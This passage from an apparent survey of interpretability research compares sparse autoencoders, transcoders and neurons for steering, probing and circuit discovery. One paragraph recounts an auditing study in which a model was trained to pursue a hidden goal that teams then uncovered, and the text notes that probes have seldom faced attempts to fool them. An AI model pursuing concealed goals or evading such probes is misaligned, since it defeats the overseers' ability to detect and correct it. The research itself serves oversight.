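Steering results have improved since AxBench. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to the input from features that affect the output, and find that few do both strongly. To measure a feature's effect on the output, they amplify it while the model processes the neutral phrase "In my experience," and check whether the words associated with the feature's direction become more likely. One feature that fired on "primary" had almost no effect, and at high strength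 it made the model repeat "school". A feature for hair had a strong effect, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

After discarding features that scored below 0.1 on this test, Arad and colleagues got AxBench steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 in two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs in those layers, and about 0.6 for LoRA. Part of the improvement came from other differences in the set-up, because Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 before discarding any features. In the later layer, those differences account for most of the improvement. Discarding features also removes their concepts from the AxBench evaluation, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts.

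In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They recorded which features fired on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched each feature to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, although prompting was still better. Prompting also scored higher with these labels than with the old descriptions, so the concepts were probably easier. But the features scored almost as high as prompting on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that the labels were mostly right about what the features do.

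Their method still worked well without the check on a feature's output, so the check looks less essential than it did in 2025. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer. Features with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so adding related features produced by splitting could help.

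These studies show that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but they don't show that SAEs are the best way to steer a model towards a concept someone can name. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking an explanation than for use in a product.

### Concepts that nobody has named

A probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs' mixed results depend on whether the researcher already knows the concept. SAEs have done badly when the researcher starts with a concept and uses the SAE to detect it or add it to the output, and well when the researcher uses the SAE to find unknown concepts. Successful uses include finding which properties of news headlines predict how many readers click on them, and which concepts a language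 model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game run by Marks and others at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it. Most teams found the goal, and a team with access to an SAE won easily. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called the study one of his favourite results in interpretability. But only a few teams took part, and Marks has since pointed out that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, also worked well.

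SAEs suit discovery better than they suit probing, but both uses need to be tested against strong baselines. A researcher could in principle search a list of neurons in the same way, so the case for using SAEs for discovery still depends on their features being easier to explain than neurons. None of the three tests from early 2025 covered discovery. They also did not cover comparing a model before and after further training, which Google DeepMind's team planned to study next.

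Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". They take little enough compute to run on every request, although few people have had a chance to try to fool them yet. He no longer expects anyone to understand a model fully enough to guarantee that it isn't deceptive, but he thinks partial understanding can still make models safer. He thinks most of the good applications of SAEs are in discovery, and he is unsure whether that justifies making them the centre of the field.

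Anthropic researchers have continued to use sparse dictionaries to study how models reach their answers. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 study of SAEs on Pythia, has since tested probes at Anthropic for detecting requests involving biological weapons and cybercrime. Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a sophisticated form of clustering, loosely tied to the model's internal mechanisms, and that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of concepts had more reason than he did to change their minds.

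## Interventions that compare neurons and dictionary features in the same model

Interventions can show whether a model uses a unit, which probes and ratings cannot, because the researcher changes some units and measures the effect on the model's predictions. Interventions also let researchers compare the sizes of circuits made of neurons and circuits made of dictionary features. A circuit is a small set of units, with their connections, that accounts for a behaviour. If features are closer than neurons to the parts a model computes with, circuits made of features should need fewer units.

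### The early results

The first comparisons favoured dictionary features over neurons. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues traced how language models choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and they needed far fewer SAE features than neurons to do so. In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, in which they replaced a model's MLP layers with cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer and later ones. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), neurons in that study reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, and substituting their reconstructions for the real outputs changed the model's predictions more.

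Both comparisons were less fair to neurons than they looked. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as their "neurons". Those coordinates are mixtures of the real neurons, produced by the layer's second matrix, the down-projection. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, still counts each coordinate of the MLP's output as an "MLP neuron" by default. Ameisen and colleagues did use real neurons, but they selected them by the size of their activations and did not report results from running their own gradient-based tracing method on neurons.

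### The subject-verb test with real neurons

Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu reran Marks's test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". Harder versions add a second noun before the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

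The measure, m, is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, the researchers set every unit outside it to its average activation and compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model prefers "are" by 4, and the preference disappears when every unit is ablated. A circuit that preserves a preference of 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. A second score, completeness, is calculated with the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. It is unrelated to the feature completeness of a dictionary. If a preference of 0.2 survives, completeness is 0.05. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

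One of the two changes Arora and colleagues made was to read the neurons before the down-projection, which alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the hidden layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the nonlinear function gives special standing to the layer's own coordinates. For example, if a single neuron distinguishes plural from singular subjects, its output vector will usually have non-zero entries in most of the residual stream's 4,096 coordinates. A circuit built from output coordinates may therefore need hundreds of units to capture what one neuron captures.

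The other change was in how to choose the units. Marks and colleagues had used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on one sentence of the pair to its value on the other. It measures how sensitive the output is to the unit at each step, then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. Ten steps require ten backward passes, and the results can be noisy in deep models.

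Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. Arora's team and a group led by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari developed it at about the same time. To compute the sensitivities, it treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a fixed number, the one that step applies to the current input. The Swish function, for example, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, that number is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The slope at this point is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input would attribute 2.18 to the input, more than the whole output, while holding the multiplier at 0.88 gives exactly 1.76.

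RelP treats normalisation and attention the same way, by fixing the divisor and the attention weights. Where a gated neuron multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the credit for each. If the numbers are 3 and 4, ordinary gradients would give each of them credit for the full product of 12, or 24 in total. RelP gives each 6, so the credit adds up correctly from one layer to the next. RelP only ranks the units, and the researchers then test the resulting circuit on the original model.

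With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. RelP closed this gap, with about 200 neurons giving nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That figure counts the same neuron at two token positions twice, and the model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each position. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs slightly but did not help SAEs on the residual stream. Neurons also did well when the team found circuits without the paired sentences, and results for two Gemma 2 models agreed in direction.

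The result removes the main evidence that neuron circuits have to be large, but it is less clear how far this generalises. Grammatical number matters in nearly every English sentence, and superposition theory already allowed such common, important concepts to have their own neurons. The comparison also used only one public set of SAEs, with dictionaries eight times the width of the residual stream, and a better dictionary might have produced even smaller circuits.

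### Why a small circuit can be hard to read

A researcher can find a circuit of 200 neurons without understanding any of them, because sparsity measures how many units a behaviour needs, while interpretability depends on whether a person can say what each unit does. The connections add to the difficulty, since Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 links among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons to reach 80% faithfulness.

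Researchers tried to read the circuit that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct uses for questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had earlier studied with cross-layer transcoders. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, the tracing found 257 neurons with high scores. The team picked out by hand 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

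Neurons chosen by their descriptions are likely to fit a clear explanation, especially when an earlier study has already proposed one, so the interventions matter more than the labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capitals of other states. Interventions on five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but intervening on the "state" group did not change it.

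One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 gave the clearest result. Changing the strength of this neuron alone made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions tested, which is good evidence that some neurons have an interpretable role. The other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit remain mostly unexplained, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

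A circuit can also be specific to one example. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, traced circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models. They kept the top 10% of units for each example, then measured what share of those units appeared in the circuits for at least half the examples. The median share for whole attention heads and MLP layers was 88.6% with one attribution method and 78.4% with RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons.

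These percentages may understate how consistent neuron circuits are. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so the top 10% is roughly 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, most of which probably matter very little. Even 4% of 23,000 is about 900 neurons that recur across examples. Ablating a task's recurring neurons also damaged that task far more than ablating another task's recurring neurons did, whereas the circuits of heads and layers were largely the same for every task.

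The two attribution methods also disagreed about which neurons belong in a circuit, which is a more serious problem. For the same task, both methods chose only 16% of the neurons that either one chose. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is about this kind of problem. Dictionary features are not an obvious remedy, since Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits built from features also lack consistency across examples and specificity to a task.

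### Neurons on a benchmark for dictionaries

In October 2025, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, put neurons through SAEBench. They treated each neuron as a dictionary feature whose direction is its output vector, and compared neurons with SAEs and transcoders in five models. In both models that they discuss in detail, the scores mostly fell in a similar range. The middle layer of Gemma-2-2B is typical:

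| Units | Explained variance | Absorption (lower is better) | Sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder features | 0.64 | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.16 | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| All neurons, random weights | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.798 |

Neurons reconstruct the layer perfectly because the layer consists of them. Their absorption score is less impressive than it looks, since an untrained model scores almost as well. If no unit cleanly represents "starts with S", other units have little to absorb. Trained neurons score only slightly higher on probing than neurons with random weights, and keeping just ten neurons per token lowers their scores further. Ye and colleagues also found that the scores for removing spurious correlations were highly unstable, which is consistent with Chanin's later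 audit.

The study therefore shows more about the benchmark than about neurons. If trained neurons and SAE features get nearly the same scores on SAEBench, either the two are about equally good or the benchmark doesn't measure how they differ. Manual inspection somewhat supported the first explanation, because people found units for recognisable concepts almost as easily among neurons as among SAE features.

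Ye and colleagues also compared transcoder features with the neurons of the layer that the transcoder imitates, and found that most features had no similar neuron. They suggest that the features may be artifacts of the transcoder rather than a description of the layer's own computation, though the same result would be likely if transcoders were separating concepts that neurons mix together.

### Transcoder features that are neurons

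A year later, Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski examined the features that do match a neuron, partly in response to Arora and Ye. Both had worked on transcoders before and so had a stake in this alternative to neurons. Shabalin had co-written *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, and Piotrowski, at Anthropic, had helped build an open-source tool for circuit tracing.

The method first splits every gated neuron into two units. When a gated neuron fires strongly, its gate is nearly always positive, but the other factor can have either sign. The neuron responds to one input direction when that factor is positive and to a different one when it is negative, so each case is treated as a separate unit. The method then keeps only the strongest few dozen units at each token, which makes the layer about as sparse as a transcoder.

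A transcoder feature is a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Chance could hardly produce such a match. In Gemma 3 4B, whose residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Across 13 public transcoders, these features formed a visible cluster, apart from the rest. Two thirds of the way through each model, they made up a small part of most dictionaries but a large part of the activity:

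| Model | Features in the transcoder | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 164,000 | 4.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

This reconciles the result with that of Ye and colleagues. Most features in a dictionary have no matching neuron, but features that have one fire, on average, more than ten times as often as those that don't. Features with a matching neuron are much rarer in the models' early layers.

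Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. As with SAEs trained this way, many features in one run had no close match in the other. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, only 22,000 had a match, which is close to the layer's 20,480 sign-split neurons. About half of these were neuron features, so some features that appear in both runs correspond to no single neuron, and nobody has explained what they are.

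The share of neuron features also depends on training. Neuron features accounted for 12.8% of activations in the million-feature transcoders, compared with 63.8% in the public transcoder at the same layer. A stricter similarity threshold may explain part of the difference. Many of the other features in a TopK transcoder had barely moved from their random starting directions, which suggests their directions are partly arbitrary. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that still fired had moved a long way.

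The layer's Jacobian provides more direct evidence. This table of numbers shows how much each output coordinate would change if each input coordinate changed slightly, and so describes what the layer computes on a given input. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone did equally well, while the other features reached only about 0.05. Adding the other features should have improved the match if they described real computation in the layer.

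### Predictions, reconstruction and rare phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski also repeated Anthropic's replacement test. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. When they kept only the strongest neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B, the predictions changed a great deal, and the reconstruction error was larger than if they had always guessed the average output. This agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues had found.

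They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the surviving neurons. This brought KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but reconstruction error remained substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models. A transcoder must therefore use some of its capacity for details of the activations that hardly affect the next token, a possibility that cannot be detected from reconstruction scores. The comparison slightly favored the neurons, because the linear maps were trained directly for low KL divergence, while the transcoders were used as released.

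Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to compare how interpretable neurons and transcoder features are. A language model reads ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then decides which unit a new passage belongs to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used the passages that activated each unit most strongly. When the passages came from the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. This fits the toy models of superposition, where weaker firings were also mixed. Transcoder features that match neurons fire only about a third as often as those neurons, so the transcoder may be useful here mainly because it cuts off the weaker firings.

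Single neurons also beat single transcoder features on the 113 probing datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. In Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.877 for the best neuron and 0.849 for the best feature. The tasks where features did better were consistently about pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and looked for units that detect them.

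Probes using eight neurons together had an AUC of about 0.98, but a set of neurons can separate two groups of sentences without any of them representing the phrase. When the researchers looked up the text that activates each chosen unit most, it contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons. The percentage for features also depends on the dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, it was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for an ordinary TopK one.

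Dictionaries therefore have a clear advantage for individually rare concepts, as the theory implies. They can also turn a mixture of polysemantic neurons into features with a single meaning. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons fire in one layer, and no single neuron represents the colour. The transcoder combines between two and four neurons into features that respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski count this as real polysemanticity that a dictionary can resolve, but they are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

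For arithmetic, dictionary features mostly matched neurons that were already known. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that carry out addition. Three public transcoders contained features that matched these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Six neurons for "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) began with the neurons, whereas the studies so far began with a behaviour that the researchers had chosen. Most of the team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, had contributed the only idea for finding features without dictionary learning in Apollo's 2024 list.

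They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its effect on the probability of the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that scored highly on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network into communities of at most 128 neurons. A few neurons matter for almost every prompt, so they excluded these "always on" neurons from the communities and left them active in the tests.

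One community contains six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. These neurons make the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel sound. For example, the model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial".

Shilov and colleagues tested this community on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without first checking whether the community was active on them. The six layers have 86,016 neurons in total.

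| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove everything except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. The top row shows that the community is necessary, and the bottom row shows that it is sufficient within these layers. The middle row is a check on the bottom one, because keeping any six neurons would seem sufficient if the model could do without the six layers altogether. The model still succeeded on a small group of prompts without the community, including fixed expressions such as "to give you an example", so it evidently has other ways to handle them.

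The six neurons are largely interchangeable. On prompts where the community passed the tests, the researchers removed its members in every possible combination. All other neurons in those six layers stayed ablated, except the always-on ones. The layer 14 neuron was the strongest, and keeping only that member reduced the average KL divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing any one of the six from the full group made almost no difference, because the others compensated. In 2022, Nanda had advised newcomers to ablate a neuron and see whether the predictions got worse, a test that would have made all six of these neurons look unimportant.

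Other communities depend on one member. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the group's KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### One prompt in ten

The method found thousands of communities, for tasks including closing parentheses, choosing "is" or "are" after "there", and multiplication. The team then counted how many new prompts they could explain with these communities. A prompt counted if, in at least one layer, a community was both necessary (removing it gave a KL divergence of at least 0.7) and sufficient (keeping only it gave at most 0.2). They also required that the prediction depend on the layer.

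Communities met this standard on 10.3% of held-out prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% when one community had to explain at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it had to explain at least twelve. Chance accounts for some of this coverage, since communities with shuffled members covered about 3% of prompts in a smaller experiment, compared with nearly 10% for the real ones.

A community "explains" a prediction only in a narrow sense. It accounts for what some MLP layers contribute to that prediction, while the attention layers and all the other MLP layers keep working normally and remain unexamined. The behaviours are also mostly simple. A language model sorted the communities by function, and 42% of them complete common phrases, while under 4% retrieve facts or compute something. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model can dedicate neurons to frequent tasks that need an exact answer.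 Their method is also better at finding frequent behaviours, which may partly explain the pattern.

The results for the remaining 90% of prompts are hard to interpret. Some of these prompts may depend on computations spread over many neurons, as the theory of superposition predicts. Others may involve small groups that the method missed because it analyzes only the last token of the prompt and assigns each neuron to only one community in any one division of the network. Shilov and colleagues do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit. They did not run the same test with dictionary features, so nobody knows whether a dictionary would cover more prompts.

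Two other Goodfire publications, both summarised by Shilov and colleagues, make a stronger case for neurons. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who had co-written both *Zoom In* and OpenAI's study of GPT-2 neurons, proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising repeatedly across related patterns. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Curt Tigges and colleagues report sparse computation by neurons in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and short descriptions that predict when a neuron will fire strongly. Neurons already did well on strong firings in the sorting test, so this result does not yet answer the doubts about weaker ones. Cammarata also co-wrote the second publication, and Owen Lewis worked on both that one and the community study, so the three are not fully independent.

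### Questions from 2022 that are open again

Exploring polysemantic neurons (Problem 1.7) had come to look pointless. If Cammarata is right, the interesting question is whether a neuron's apparently separate meanings have something in common. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting neurons into narrower parts, includes examples that are hard to reconcile with Cammarata's view. One neuron in a small Gemma model responds to web-page styling and conversational prose. Another responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose, although its automated interpretability score is 0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's wider activations fall into several coherent clusters. Cataloguing these clusters would show how often a neuron's meanings are related.

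Problem 9.44 was to find neurons that are monosemantic over their entire activation range. The sorting test suggests that typical neurons are unlikely to qualify, but its results are averaged over pairs and can't be used to identify exceptions. Neuron features might be a good place to look for them.

The "an" community of neurons is now a well-tested answer to problem 9.46, which is to find a concept that several neurons share. Its neurons are also relevant to problem 9.25, which is about neurons that strengthen a fading signal. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities may work by reinforcing one or two directions from layer to layer. Comparing the neurons' output vectors could test this.

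Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs make MLP layers sparser, even though they weren't intended to make them interpretable. Mixture-of-experts models, for instance, have many small MLPs and use only a few of them for each token. In the test with pairs of words, 20.1% of the neurons chosen from the experts of one such model, Gemma 4 26B, had the right phrase in their strongest example, compared with none in Gemma 3 4B. The two models differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train matched pairs of models, as Nanda did to compare GELU and SoLU.

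Problem 1.5, to reverse engineer a neuron in a model with several layers, is now more practical because researchers can start from a neuron whose effect they have already measured. Shilov and colleagues show what the six "an" neurons do and how they compensate for one another, but have not yet worked out from the input weights how each one detects the article.
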